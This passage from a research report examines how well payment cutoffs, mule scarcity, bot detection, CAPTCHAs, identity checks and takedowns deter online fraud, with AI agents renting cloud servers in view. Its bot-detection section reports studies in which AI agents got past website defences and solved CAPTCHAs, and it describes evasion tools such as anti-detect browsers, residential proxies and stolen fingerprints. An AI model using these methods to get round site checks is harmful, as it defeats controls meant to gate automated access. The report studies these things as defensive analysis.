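A few years later, researchers and PayPal tried a similar approach against booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks by subscription. Most booters took payment through PayPal, whose accounts are much easier to open than merchant accounts. In 2014 the researchers monitored 23 booters for about six weeks, then began reporting their accounts to PayPal, which froze them and any money in them.

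After the booters' PayPal accounts were reported, the average life of an account fell from about eight days to three. The share of booters that could take PayPal payments on a typical day soon fell from 70–80% to around 10%, then fluctuated between 10% and 30%. Seven of the 23 booters closed. But between them the booters went through 133 new PayPal accounts in about seven weeks, and two replaced accounts fast enough to avoid any long interruption. The study was too short to show whether the others would have learned to do the same.

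The records of a booter called vDOS cover a longer period, because someone hacked it and leaked its database. *Booted*, by Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, found that vDOS earned more than $597,000 in two years and launched 915,000 attacks. According to their monthly figures, published by Krebs on Security (2017), income peaked at over $42,000 in the month before PayPal began to act against vDOS. In August 2015, PayPal payments fell by $12,458, or 44%, from their average over the previous five months. Bitcoin payments rose by $6,360, making up for about half of the loss.

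vDOS then found other companies to process its card payments, and they brought in $18,167 in September 2015. As those companies apparently learned what it was selling, this income dwindled to $1,700 by the following June. By summer 2016 vDOS was earning just over $20,000 a month, almost all of it in Bitcoin. The number of attacks had fallen by about 40%, from just under 100,000 a month to just under 60,000.

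An anonymous commenter on the Krebs article disputed that vDOS was worse off, arguing that PayPal had been freezing so much of the money that the owners kept less than half, so $20,000 in Bitcoin was an improvement. The commenter offered no evidence, but the objection has some merit because the researchers counted what customers paid rather than what the owners managed to withdraw. The fall in attacks doesn't depend on that distinction, but it could have had other causes, since the researchers had no similar booter to compare with vDOS and their attack data were incomplete.

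Even by the researchers' figures, losing PayPal roughly halved the business but did not close it. Pandey, Brunt and McCoy (2017) found in *Undermining Cybercrime* that customers who had paid through PayPal or other regulated services were unlikely to switch to Bitcoin. Customers of the bulletproof host MaxiDed were much more willing to use Bitcoin. Cutting off conventional payments therefore seems to do the most damage to a business whose customers are ordinary people with bank cards.

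### Why bank thieves need mules

A thief who has stolen someone's online banking password has to get the money out by bank transfer, so a merchant account is of little use. Banks can reverse many transfers once they discover the fraud, so the thief needs a mule to receive the money and send it on in a form that is hard to reverse. Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* that the supply of mules therefore limits bank theft far more than the supply of passwords does.

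Florêncio and Herley start from an American rule that limits a consumer's loss from an unauthorised electronic transfer to $50 if the consumer reports it promptly. Most banks waive even that. If anyone with a password could make an untraceable, irreversible transfer, dishonest customers could send their savings to a secret second account, claim that a thief had done it and collect a refund. Banks could not then offer refunds. Florêncio and Herley infer that banks let customers transfer money with a password alone only when the bank can take it back. For irreversible payments, such as cash sent through Western Union, the sender had to appear in person, show identification and sign.

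A mule turns a reversible payment into an irreversible one. In Florêncio and Herley's example, a thief transfers $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and sends $8,100 to the thief by Western Union. When the victim complains, the bank refunds the $9,000 and reclaims it from the mule. The mule has only the $900 left and still owes $8,100, the amount the thief gained.

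That is true only if the mule can pay. In an earlier paper, *Phishing and Money Mules*, Florêncio and Herley suggest that banks probably recover about 30% of the money from mules, the same share as they recover from fraudulent cheques. At that rate, the bank would recover $2,700 of the $9,000 and lose $6,300, while the mule would lose $1,800 after counting the commission.

This gives banks a strong reason to look for mules among their own customers. A customer who receives money from strangers and immediately sends most of it abroad is easy to suspect, and the customer's bank can ask the sending bank to check whether the payment was genuine. Without that check, the victim might not notice for weeks or months.

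Florêncio and Herley infer that mules were scarce partly from the number of stolen passwords. In ten days, researchers found 8,310 banking passwords collected by a single botnet, a rate of about 303,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handled only one transfer and that each was worth slightly less than $10,000 to the thieves. Using all the passwords from that one botnet would therefore have required about 300,000 mules a year. Stolen logins also sold for 5% of the account balance or less, which suggests that getting the money out was harder than stealing the logins.

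The low prices have other possible explanations. Many of the logins may not have worked, and Florêncio and Herley say that sellers often cheated. They also say that the banks' fraud detection, rather than a shortage of mules, may have been the bottleneck. Their evidence shows that thieves had far more passwords than they could use, but it can't distinguish between these two causes.

The argument also applies only to consumers. The blog post *On Money Mules and Credential Theft* (jabenninghoff, 2012) reports Krebs's objection that the main victims were small and medium-sized businesses, which must bear such losses themselves. Florêncio and Herley accept that businesses lack the same protection, but point out that there are far fewer businesses than consumers. If 1% of America's small businesses lost $10,000 each in a year, thieves would make $125 million.

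Banks often reversed thefts from organisations as well. In five cases that Florêncio and Herley draw from Krebs's reporting, thieves tried to take about $5 million in total, and banks blocked or reversed about $4 million. About 20% of the money got through, though five cases that reached a journalist may not be typical.

### Are mules still scarce?

European police, banks and their partners have run a joint operation against money mules since 2016. The 2021 results in the table below come from the European Banking Federation (2021), which takes part in the operation. The 2022 and 2023 results come mainly from the Federation's announcements *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022) and *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*.

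| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mules identified | 18,351 | 8,755 | 10,759 |
| Recruiters identified | 324 | 222 | 474 |
| Arrests | 1,803 | 2,469 | 1,013 |
| Losses prevented | €67.5 million | €17.5 million | Over €32 million |

These numbers are weak evidence of whether mules are becoming more common, because they depend on how hard and how long the police looked. They do show roughly how much money each mule moves. For 2023, OCCRP's *Global Operation Targets Money Mules* reports 10,736 fraudulent transactions and losses of more than €100 million. That is about one transaction per mule, averaging at least €9,300, which is close to what Krebs reported more than a decade earlier.

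The match could be partly luck. In 2021 the operation recorded only 7,000 fraudulent transactions for more than 18,000 mules. But Eurojust (2025), the EU agency that helps prosecutors work together, describes a case that suggests a similar amount per mule. A gang recruited hundreds of mules to launder the proceeds of an online fraud that made at least €3 million. If there were 300 mules, they moved an average of about €10,000 each.

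British figures seem to show rapid growth in money mule cases. Cifas, a non-profit through which nearly 800 organisations share fraud data, introduced a category for mules in 2025. Its *Fraudscape 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 such cases that year. Its update, *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026), reports more than 13,000 in the first half of 2026, up 69% on the same period of 2025.

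If both releases count the same kind of case, there were about 7,700 cases in the first half of 2025 and about 14,300 in the second half. The figure for early 2026 would then be slightly lower than the second-half figure. Much of the apparent growth may be due to the change in recording. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* attributes some of it to the new category and to better detection.

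According to Which?, scammers persuaded people in Britain to send them £576.4 million by bank transfer in 2025, in 248,070 cases. That is about £26,000 for each of the 22,000 mules on record, roughly three times the amount implied by the European figures for 2023. Some mules may move more than one payment, and some of the money may leave by other routes, but the gap also suggests that banks fail to record many mules.

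These scams also weaken the claim that mules bear the loss. The victims make the payments themselves, but since October 2024 British banks have had to refund most victims, up to £85,000, whether or not they get the money back from the mule. Banks and other payment companies reimbursed 89% of eligible losses between then and the end of 2025.

Criminals can still recruit people on a large scale to move money for them. Cifas describes recruiters who use social media and fake jobs and business opportunities, and reports that 57% of the British cases in early 2026 involved people under 30. Older people also take part. In October 2026 Latvian police detained a man born in 1959 who had collected cash from fraud victims and taken some of it abroad, according to Daily Baltic's *Police arrest 11 suspected money mules and couriers in October* (2026). He said a foreign company had offered him a job.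 He had never met his employer, and all his instructions came by phone or messaging app.

Mules therefore don't seem scarce enough to keep fraud small. But they seem to become unusable quickly, and a criminal who wants to move more money has to keep recruiting.

### Buying laundering from specialists

Criminals who don't want to recruit mules can pay someone else to move their money. CEPOL's *EMPACT 2025 results*, a summary of joint police operations in the EU, describes a group that sold underground banking to other criminal networks, using couriers to move large amounts of cash. Over four days of action in 2024 and 2025, police arrested 28 people and seized or froze €8.2 million in cash, €28 million in cryptocurrency and about €2 million in bank accounts and other assets.

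Almost three-quarters of that money was in cryptocurrency and about 5% was in bank accounts or other assets. Police may have found some kinds of money easier to seize than others, and the assets held on one day don't show how much had passed through banks earlier. Still, a bank that closed every account it could link to the group would have left most of this money untouched. Another operation in 2025 broke up a parallel banking organisation with links to migrant smuggling and led to 17 arrests and the seizure of €4.5 million.

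### Merchant accounts and mules compared

Mules and payment companies that serve risky merchants charge criminals about the same. Florêncio and Herley describe a mule who keeps 10% of each transfer, and McCoy and colleagues report that the payment companies might charge 10% or more. The two routes differ much more in how much money they can move and how badly losing one hurts the criminals who use it.

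A seller can take $1 million through a single merchant account. Moving the same amount in $9,000 transfers would take about 111 mules if each handled one transfer. A seller who loses the merchant account can't make card sales until they find another, which takes days or weeks, and the bank may keep several hundred thousand dollars. A thief who loses a mule loses at most the money that mule is holding and can keep using the others. Merchant accounts are therefore harder and more expensive to replace, but mules are harder to scale because moving more money requires recruiting more of them.

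Merchant accounts and money mules both depend on an identity that a bank has accepted, but it need not be the criminal's own. A merchant account needs a registered business that can withstand a bank's questions, although that business may be a shell company controlled by a payment processor. A mule has usually held an ordinary account for some time, so the bank has already checked a real person's documents. A criminal could instead open accounts under false names, but would have to keep opening new ones because banks quickly freeze accounts that receive stolen money.

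The recruiter doesn't have to show the mule any identification. When a bank traces a stolen payment, it finds the mule, who may know nothing about the employer except a phone number. In the 2023 European operation, police identified about 23 mules for every recruiter.

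## How well do websites tell automated visitors from people?

PurpleUrchin's operators needed automated programs, or bots, to open more than 130,000 accounts under false names. Websites try to spot bots when they arrive, often before checking a name or a card. Bots are also used to try out stolen passwords, copy prices from shops and inflate the audience figures that advertisers pay for. Websites can't simply block all bots, because some are welcome, such as those that index pages for search engines.

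### The signals a website can use

Every visitor has a network address, and companies sell lists of addresses that belong to datacentres or have a history of abuse. A script on the page can also read the device fingerprint, including screen size, fonts, time zone and number of processor cores. The same script can record typing, scrolling and mouse movements. If these checks are inconclusive, the website can show a CAPTCHA.

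Many websites buy bot detection from a specialist. As Amin Azad, Starov and colleagues explain in *Web Runner 2049* (2020), the specialist's script collects each visitor's fingerprint, and the website reports what the visitor does, such as trying to log in. The specialist returns a risk score, much as a payment processor does for a purchase. The website then lets the visitor in, shows a CAPTCHA, slows them down or blocks them. A specialist that recognises a bot on one customer's website can block it on all the others.

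IP addresses are a weak signal on their own, partly because residential proxies let bots use household connections. In *BADPASS*, Chiapponi, Dacier and colleagues argue that these proxies give attackers the advantage. Ordinary AI products appear to use them too. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) had AI agents visit test websites. Two commercial cloud-based agents each connected through more than 30 networks, and only 1–2% of their addresses looked like datacentre addresses.

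Websites can also let in obviously automated visitors if they come from an address with a good reputation. Cloudflare's free bot protection let in simple download programs that openly identified themselves, which the researchers attributed to their university's good reputation.

### How a fingerprint picks out a device

The identifying power of a trait is measurable in bits. One bit halves the number of devices that a visitor could be using, so a trait that one device in eight shares is worth three bits. In general, a trait found on a share *p* of devices is worth log₂(1/*p*) bits. Here is an invented example:

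- One device in 16 has the visitor's time zone: 4 bits.
- One in 32 has the same screen size: 5 bits.
- One in 1,024 has the same list of fonts: 10 bits.

Together these make 19 bits, enough to narrow a match to one device in 524,288. In a country with 50 million devices, about 95 would match. Another seven bits would bring the expected number below one. But the bits can be added only if the traits are independent, and many aren't. For example, a phone's model determines its screen size, so the screen size adds no information once the model is known.

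*Fingerprinting the Fingerprinters* (Iqbal, Englehardt and Shafiq, 2020) cites studies in which 83–90% of devices had a unique fingerprint. But fingerprints change, and 37% of the people who returned to one test site had more than one. *Detecting Bot Detection* (2026) cites a study that found fingerprinting on over a quarter of the 10,000 most visited websites.

A cloud provider can use fingerprints to link accounts. If one computer opens a hundred trial accounts under different names, a shared fingerprint may reveal that they have the same owner. Anti-detect browsers are designed to hide this link by giving each account its own false fingerprint, so that one computer looks like many unrelated ones. Fraudsters use them to run batches of accounts and to log in to stolen ones. Some marketers and online sellers also use them to keep more accounts than a platform allows.

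A false fingerprint can reveal a bot if any two of its traits contradict each other, and thirty traits form 435 pairs. *FP-Inconsistent* (Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that bots claiming to be iPhones reported 83 different screen resolutions, although real iPhones have only 12. One seller of "European" visitors delivered traffic almost entirely from European IP addresses, but only 56% of the browsers had a matching time zone.

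A rare trait is weak evidence that a visitor is automated, since an honest person may own an unusual device. A combination of traits that no real device would have is much stronger evidence, although privacy tools can produce one on an honest person's computer.

### How many bots get through?

Amin Azad and colleagues tested ten detection services, using their own website and the websites of the services' customers. Their bots ranged from simple scripts to automated versions of real browsers. More than 75% of protected websites stopped the basic bots, but the most successful tools got past up to 82% of those websites. The services were best at recognising tools that attackers had already overused.

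The researchers also had bots log in to their own test accounts from an unfamiliar device and place, as a thief with a stolen password would. The best tool succeeded 82.5% of the time and the worst 40–60%. One service never blocked a bot that was copying pages, but it stopped every attempt to guess passwords after five tries. It did this without fingerprinting, by limiting how often anyone could try to log in.

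Amin Azad and colleagues chose their own bots, which may not resemble the ones criminals use. Venugopalan and colleagues instead bought traffic from 20 sellers who promised realistic visitors. They gave each seller a different secret web address, so they knew every visit to those addresses came from a bot. Between September and November 2023 they recorded 507,080 requests and checked them with two commercial services, DataDome and BotD. They then wrote rules to catch contradictory fingerprints and used them alongside each service's verdicts.

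| Service | Advertised accuracy | Bots caught | Bots caught with the added rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataDome | 99% | 55.4% | 76.9% |
| BotD | 99.5% | 47.1% | 70.9% |

The advertised accuracy figures don't necessarily conflict with the measured ones, because accuracy usually also counts the human visitors a service correctly lets in. If 2% of a website's visitors are bots and the service misses half of them, it can still be 99% accurate. The results also varied widely by seller, with DataDome missing 3% of one seller's bots and 97% of another's.

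These bots only had to load a page, and the sellers had designed them to fool advertisers. A bot that opens an account has to do more, which gives a website more chances to detect it.

To measure false alarms, Venugopalan and colleagues set up a web page and sent students to it. The new rules wrongly flagged about 70 of the 2,206 requests (3.16%), possibly because some students were experimenting with tools that disguise a browser. The rules also flagged every request from Tor, a browser that hides its users' location. The researchers therefore suggest showing flagged visitors a CAPTCHA instead of blocking them.

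AI agents are harder to stop than older bots because they can read an unfamiliar page and decide what to do. Fayolle and colleagues tested six agents on websites behind nine different sets of defences. Two agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past all nine, though Claude for Chrome failed one of the CAPTCHAs with a different model. Some agents offer a "stealth" mode, but it often backfired, and two agents failed checks in stealth mode that they had passed without it.

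The researchers' own classifier, which classified each visit as human or as coming from a particular tool, did much better than the defences. It was right 59.6% of the time from addresses alone, 93.1% from browser traits, and 99.3% when it combined these with details of how the browser sets up an encrypted connection. But all the human visits came from the researchers' own two machines, so the test can't show how often the classifier would mistake other people for bots.

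*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) used a broader human sample, comparing seven AI agents with 56 students using their own computers. The agents behaved differently from the students. Their pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, and they pasted text or typed it with only milliseconds between keys. On tasks it had seen in training, a classifier that used behaviour alone scored above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. On a task it hadn't seen, its score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, but adding browser traits brought it back above 0.93. Cloudflare's free tools blocked only one of the seven agents, probably because that agent identifies itself.

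Most of the agents in these two studies did little to pass as people. The classifiers would probably do worse against an operator trying to evade them.

### Who solves the CAPTCHAs?

By 2010 an industry was selling CAPTCHA solutions, some from software and some from workers who solved the puzzles as they appeared. Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues argued in *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010) that the puzzles should be judged in economic terms. In a passage quoted in *Economics of CAPTCHA* (2010), they called CAPTCHAs "a low-impact mechanism that adds friction to the attacker's business model". The friction lets websites use more expensive and annoying defences on fewer visitors.

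People solve CAPTCHAs for very little money. The security company F5 tried working for 2Captcha, a CAPTCHA-solving service, and earned about $0.0004 per puzzle, or $1.92 for an eight-hour day at six seconds a puzzle. At that rate, solving one CAPTCHA for each of PurpleUrchin's 130,000 accounts would have cost $52 in wages, though the service charges its customers more than it pays its workers. Getting the same number of accounts past a phone check at the American price of 26 cents each would have cost about $34,000. Krebs on Security (2012) concluded that CAPTCHAs would remain ineffective against automated sign-ups as long as people would solve them for pennies a day.

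Programs became better than people at solving many types of CAPTCHA. In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 puzzles and compared the results with those of bots. People were right 50–85% of the time, depending on the type of puzzle, and bots 85–100%. Bots were also faster on every type except one that uses images, which took both about 18 seconds. At 18 seconds each, a million puzzles would take honest visitors 5,000 hours, while an attacker could pay workers $400 to solve the same number. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 people using Google's reCAPTCHA v2, concluded that websites should stop using it.

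Newer puzzles ask the visitor to drag pieces, rotate objects or click things in order, and AI models at first did poorly on many of them. In *MCA-Bench* (2025), models scored over 96% on simple puzzles but as little as 2.5% on ones that needed physical interaction or several steps of reasoning. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025), the best agents also scored far below humans.

By early 2026, some models could solve the puzzles websites use to detect bots nearly as well as people. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and GPT-5.4 70.0%, while the other five each solved less than 60%. Success rates fell when the test also checked whether the model's clicks and drags were consistent with its answer.

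Models scored lower on a harder test, *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026). On its 4,000 puzzles of 20 types, three commercial models scored between 49.4% and 69.2%, while people scored 94.1%. The human score came from only two people, and the public may do worse, as it did in Searles and colleagues' study. AI companies have also released stronger models since.

Even a model with one of the lower scores could get in by trying repeatedly. A model that solves half the puzzles needs two attempts on average, if the website keeps offering new ones. Allowing only one attempt would also turn away many people.

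### Stolen fingerprints at Genesis Market

Amin Azad and colleagues suggest that fingerprints work better for recognising a customer's usual device than for recognising known bots. A thief with the right password but an unfamiliar computer would then stand out. Genesis Market, which opened in March 2018, sold criminals a way to avoid this.

The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Marketplace Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* reports that Genesis offered data from more than 1.5 million infected computers, including over 80 million sets of login details. It also sold the victims' device fingerprints and cookies, the small files websites use to recognize a browser. The fingerprints and cookies made the buyer look like the account's owner to websites' fraud checks. According to The Record, rival markets for stolen logins didn't offer fingerprints.

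A fingerprint copied from a real computer should be free of the contradictions an invented one may contain, and the website may already trust it. The supply is limited, though, because somebody has to infect each victim's computer first. A stolen fingerprint is also most useful for getting into that victim's existing accounts, which could suit a thief who wants the higher limits of an established cloud account.

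Police shut down Genesis in April 2023. Eurojust reports more than 100 arrests and 200 searches in 13 countries.

### A barrier or a cost?

For a single account, bot detection mostly adds a cost, and usually a small one. At the rates that Venugopalan and colleagues measured, a bot operator facing DataDome needed 2.2 visits on average to get one through. The added rules raise that to 4.3, which hardly matters if each visit costs a fraction of a cent.

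Better detection matters more if each failed attempt uses up something valuable. Suppose a website spots the bot only after it has entered a stolen card, and the thief can't use that card again. If a working card costs $21, the same improvement in detection would nearly double the cost of each success, from $47 to $91. That is still well below the $280 that a fraudster would earn from a $1,000 cloud bill at Charles Parks's rate.

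Bot detection is more effective when an attacker needs many login attempts or accounts. A limit of five login attempts stops a program that has to guess a thousand passwords, however human it looks. A provider that links accounts by their fingerprints can close a whole batch at once. Yet an attacker can still open many accounts before being stopped, as PurpleUrchin's accounts show. An AI agent that needs only one or two servers could get by with far fewer.

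### Whose agent is it?

Many customers now send AI agents to shop, book tickets or rent servers for them, which is weakening the assumption behind bot detection that websites would rather deal with people. A website may want to admit an agent buying a train ticket and block one copying its pages, even if both run on the same software. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) therefore treats the problem as attribution, which means identifying which agent is visiting as well as whether the visitor is automated.

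Agents can identify themselves through Web Bot Auth by attaching a cryptographic signature to their requests, which is much harder to fake than a name. But Wang and colleagues point out that signing is voluntary, and four of the seven agents they tested didn't take part. A website that refused every unsigned agent would therefore lose honest customers. If it admits them, it has to rely on fingerprints and behaviour, which may reveal the software but not who is using it.

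A signature doesn't identify the user either. If OpenAI's agent signs a request, the website learns that the agent is OpenAI's, but not which customer instructed it. Cloudflare's scheme for letting agents open accounts deals with this by having Stripe vouch for a human user. An agent can then openly identify itself as automated and still get a server, provided somebody has checked the person behind it.

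## Do identity checks keep anonymous customers out?

Stripe can vouch for an agent's user only because it has already checked who that user is. Banks and payment companies make such checks because the law requires them to, but most companies that rent out servers have no such duty.

### What banks must ask

Before an American bank opens an account, it must collect the customer's name, date of birth, address and an identification number. It must then verify the customer's identity, for example against a passport. For most business accounts it must also identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. The policy paper *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025) says these "know your customer" (KYC) rules became prominent in the 1990s and 2000s, when governments wanted to curb money laundering and terrorist financing.

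In November 2026 the US Treasury's financial crimes agency proposed three changes to the rules on beneficial owners. The changes cover matters such as how often a bank must collect ownership information, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

In 2021, the US government asked cloud providers what data they collected from new customers and learned that there was no standard set. Providers normally required an email address and a means of payment, which leaves identity checks to the customer's bank, if one is involved.

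### The American plan to identify foreign cloud customers

On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make American cloud providers identify their foreign customers. Three years later, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposal as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), which argues that foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving quickly to new ones after an attack. Some rented through foreign resellers, who might not record their clients' identities, so a court order to the provider might not identify the hacker.

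Under the proposal, a provider would have to verify the identity of each foreign customer and make its foreign resellers do the same. It would also have to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The department could restrict or ban accounts held by people with a record of abuse or from a country where such abuse was common. Providers with a good programme for deterring abuse could apply for an exemption from the identity checks.

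Some commenters in 2021 expected the checks to fail because hackers would know how to avoid them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that good security practices would work better than identifying customers. The technology think tank ITIF supported the aim but thought the proposal's flaws would make it ineffective (*Comments to the Department of Commerce*, 2024). Others warned that honest AI developers would move to foreign providers to avoid the checks, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*.

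The proposal has apparently never become law. The last step recorded by Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* is the close of comments on 29 April 2024. In January 2025 Trump revoked the Biden order behind the section on AI training, but not his own order on identifying customers. In September 2025 *How to Regulate the Cloud* still urged Congress to have the rule finished, without the AI section. In December 2026 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, planned to renew his call for the government to make cloud companies screen customers who develop AI and report suspicious behaviour, according to The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026). This suggests that the companies still had no such duty.

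The rule probably would not have stopped the two big cloud frauds of 2017 and 2021. Charles Parks was an American, so the requirement to identify foreign customers would not have applied to him. Ho Jun Jia was in Singapore, but he opened his largest account using an American's name and card. To catch him, AWS would have had to doubt that its customer was American.

### The chip rule of November 2026

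A different American rule, easily mistaken for the missing identity check, took effect on 19 November 2026. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from getting round export restrictions on advanced chips by using them remotely in a third country. Until then, companies could do this legally. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that the bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

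According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips, anywhere in the world, if it knows that a datacentre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The rule also covers companies whose parent is headquartered in one of these places. Datacentres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

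"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Linked datacentres are counted together, so a provider cannot stay under the limit by spreading one customer's work over several connected sites.

The rule concerns only where a large corporate customer has its headquarters, so a provider can comply without knowing who rents its smaller machines. A single copy of a large AI model often runs on about eight chips, roughly a hundredth of the threshold. An anonymous customer renting that many would face only the provider's own checks.

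Large customers should face more questions. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes a chip-export rule as requiring datacentres to carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including their direct and indirect owners. An earlier rule, from January 2026, also made know-your-customer checks a condition of certain licences. The company receiving the chips had to screen remote users, and the applicant had to list any in China, Russia and six other places, according to BIS. Both rules apply only to particular chips, so a provider with older or unrestricted hardware has no duty under either.

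### An experiment with 3,700 firms

Firms may not check customers' identities even where the rules require it. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) tested this in *Global Shell Games*, using shell companies, which exist only on paper. Under international standards, firms that set up companies for clients should identify the companies' real owners. Without this check, a criminal can open a bank account or rent servers in the name of a company that can't be traced to its owner.

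The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially. They sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries. Some of the invented customers came from countries with little corruption, such as Norway. Others came from countries known for corruption and said they worked in government procurement. Still others had profiles that suggested terrorist financing. The researchers assigned the emails to firms at random, so they could attribute differences in the replies to differences in the customers' profiles.

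Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. A customer who kept writing to firms would therefore need about two replies, on average, to find one that didn't ask for proper identification, and four or five to find one that asked for no documents.

Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. The havens had been under international pressure for years, while American law did not then require these firms to identify a company's owners. The Dutch hosting company likewise acted on complaints mainly when the complainant could hurt it.

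Reminding firms of the standards made no difference, even when the email mentioned penalties, but offering extra money for secrecy made them less likely to ask for documents. This is a problem for any check that companies run on their own paying customers, because the customers with the most to hide may also be willing to pay the most.

The 48% is only an approximate pass rate because many firms never replied, and some of those may have been quietly turning down a suspicious customer. The researchers also stopped before buying anything, so a firm that seemed careless in its first email might have asked for a passport later. The experiment is still much better evidence than a count of known criminals, because the researchers knew how many attempts they had made and which ones should have failed.

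### What the price of a fake account measures

The University of Cambridge's index of fake-account prices offers another way to test an identity check. If sellers compete, the price of a verification should settle near their costs, which include the SIM card, equipment, labour and risk. A check that is harder to pass raises those costs, and therefore the price.

The price therefore measures replacement cost and is a poor guide to how often verifications work. If sellers gave no refunds for failures, then at the average American price of 26 cents per verification, a fake Facebook account would cost about $1.24 from the seller whose verifications worked 21% of the time and 29 cents or less from the one whose verifications worked over 90% of the time.

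Japan's photo identification rule limits how many numbers one seller can collect, which helps explain why a verification there costs about sixty times as much as in Russia. But requiring identification by law isn't enough to make verifications expensive. Russia also requires identification to buy a SIM card, yet a verification there costs 2 cents less than in Britain, where anyone can buy a prepaid SIM card without it.

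Demand affects the price too. The researchers found that in the month before a national election, the price of a verification rose 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. Those apps can show a user's phone number to other users, so somebody who wants to pass as a local voter needs a local number. The check had not become stricter, so a price increase can mean that more people are buying.

If a company accepts phone numbers from any country, a fraudster can buy one where they are cheapest, so the price in the strictest country hardly matters. Japan's rules protect a cloud provider only if it requires customers in Japan to use Japanese numbers.

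### North Korean workers with American names

Employers usually check identity more thoroughly than cloud providers do. They interview applicants, check references and, in the United States, must examine documents that show a new employee's identity and right to work. North Korea has still placed thousands of programmers in remote jobs abroad under false names, and they send most of their pay to the government.

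The best-documented case is that of Christina Chapman, who helped such workers from her home in Arizona from October 2020 to October 2023. According to the US Department of Justice, the scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans to get work at 309 American companies and brought in more than $17 million. Employers sent laptops to Chapman's home, where she kept them running so that the workers seemed to be logging in from the United States. The workers' wages also passed through her accounts.

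A stolen identity gets through many checks because it belongs to a real person, so the name matches the date of birth and a background check finds no crimes. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American company that trains people to recognise online fraud, reported that it had hired a North Korean programmer after four video interviews and a background check. The applicant had used a stolen American identity and a doctored stock photograph. KnowBe4 noticed only when the new employee's laptop started loading malware, and it cut the machine off within about half an hour.

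Nobody can calculate a pass rate from such cases, because most employers who turned these workers away didn't know they had done so or didn't say. Amazon, an exception, said in December 2025 that it had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Koreans from joining the company since April 2024, though it could not count any it had missed. Stricter checks seem to help, since workers in Chapman's scheme also applied to two American government agencies and largely failed.

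However, the scheme needed a lot of human help. Somebody had to steal the identities, appear on camera and receive the laptops at an American address. Like a money mule, the helper at that address was the person police could find, and in July 2025 a judge sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison. For three years the checks failed to keep the North Koreans out, but they made the scheme depend on someone who could be arrested. An AI agent would probably need the same kind of help to pass a similar check, since AI models were still falling short on identity checks in August 2025.

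### Who bears the cost of stricter checks?

To check identities as thoroughly as a careful employer does, a cloud provider would have to collect documents from millions of honest customers. The i2Coalition (2024), a trade group for hosting and internet infrastructure companies, objected to the American proposal partly because of its effect on people who value the privacy and security of their data. Some customers, such as journalists working under hostile governments, have good reasons to rent a server anonymously.

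The identity documents that companies collect can also leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed photographs of about 70,000 users' IDs. Many of these users had sent them in to prove their age. Such leaks add to the supply of stolen identities, which makes other companies' checks easier to pass.

The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people lack official identification, most of them in poorer countries. Few of them are trying to rent a server today, but a strict identity check would exclude them all, while a fraudster with a stolen passport might still pass.

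A provider could reduce these burdens by letting anyone with a working card rent a small server and asking for documents only when a customer wants many GPUs. Smith's proposal is narrower than the 2024 one in this respect, because it concerns customers who develop AI. The provider would hold far fewer passports, and its staff could spend longer checking each one. But small accounts would be as easy to open anonymously as they are now.

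## What happens after a takedown?

A company that mistakenly accepts a criminal as a customer can still cut them off later, and police can take down many websites or servers at once. Because these takedowns are sudden and happen on known dates, researchers can treat them as natural experiments and compare crime levels before and after.

Much of the best evidence concerns booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks. Outsiders can count many of the attacks, and police have seized booters repeatedly since 2018.

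### How a before-and-after study works

It would be misleading simply to compare the week before a takedown with the week after. Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, studied attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, when the weekly number was growing by about 1% a week and also varied with the school holidays. They therefore used a model that predicts how many attacks there would have been anyway:

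ln(expected attacks in a week) = constant + trend + season + effect of the takedown

The last term applies only to the weeks in which the takedown seems to have had an effect. For a set of seizures in December 2018, it was −0.393. Since e^−0.393 is about 0.675, attacks were about 32% below the number expected without the seizures.

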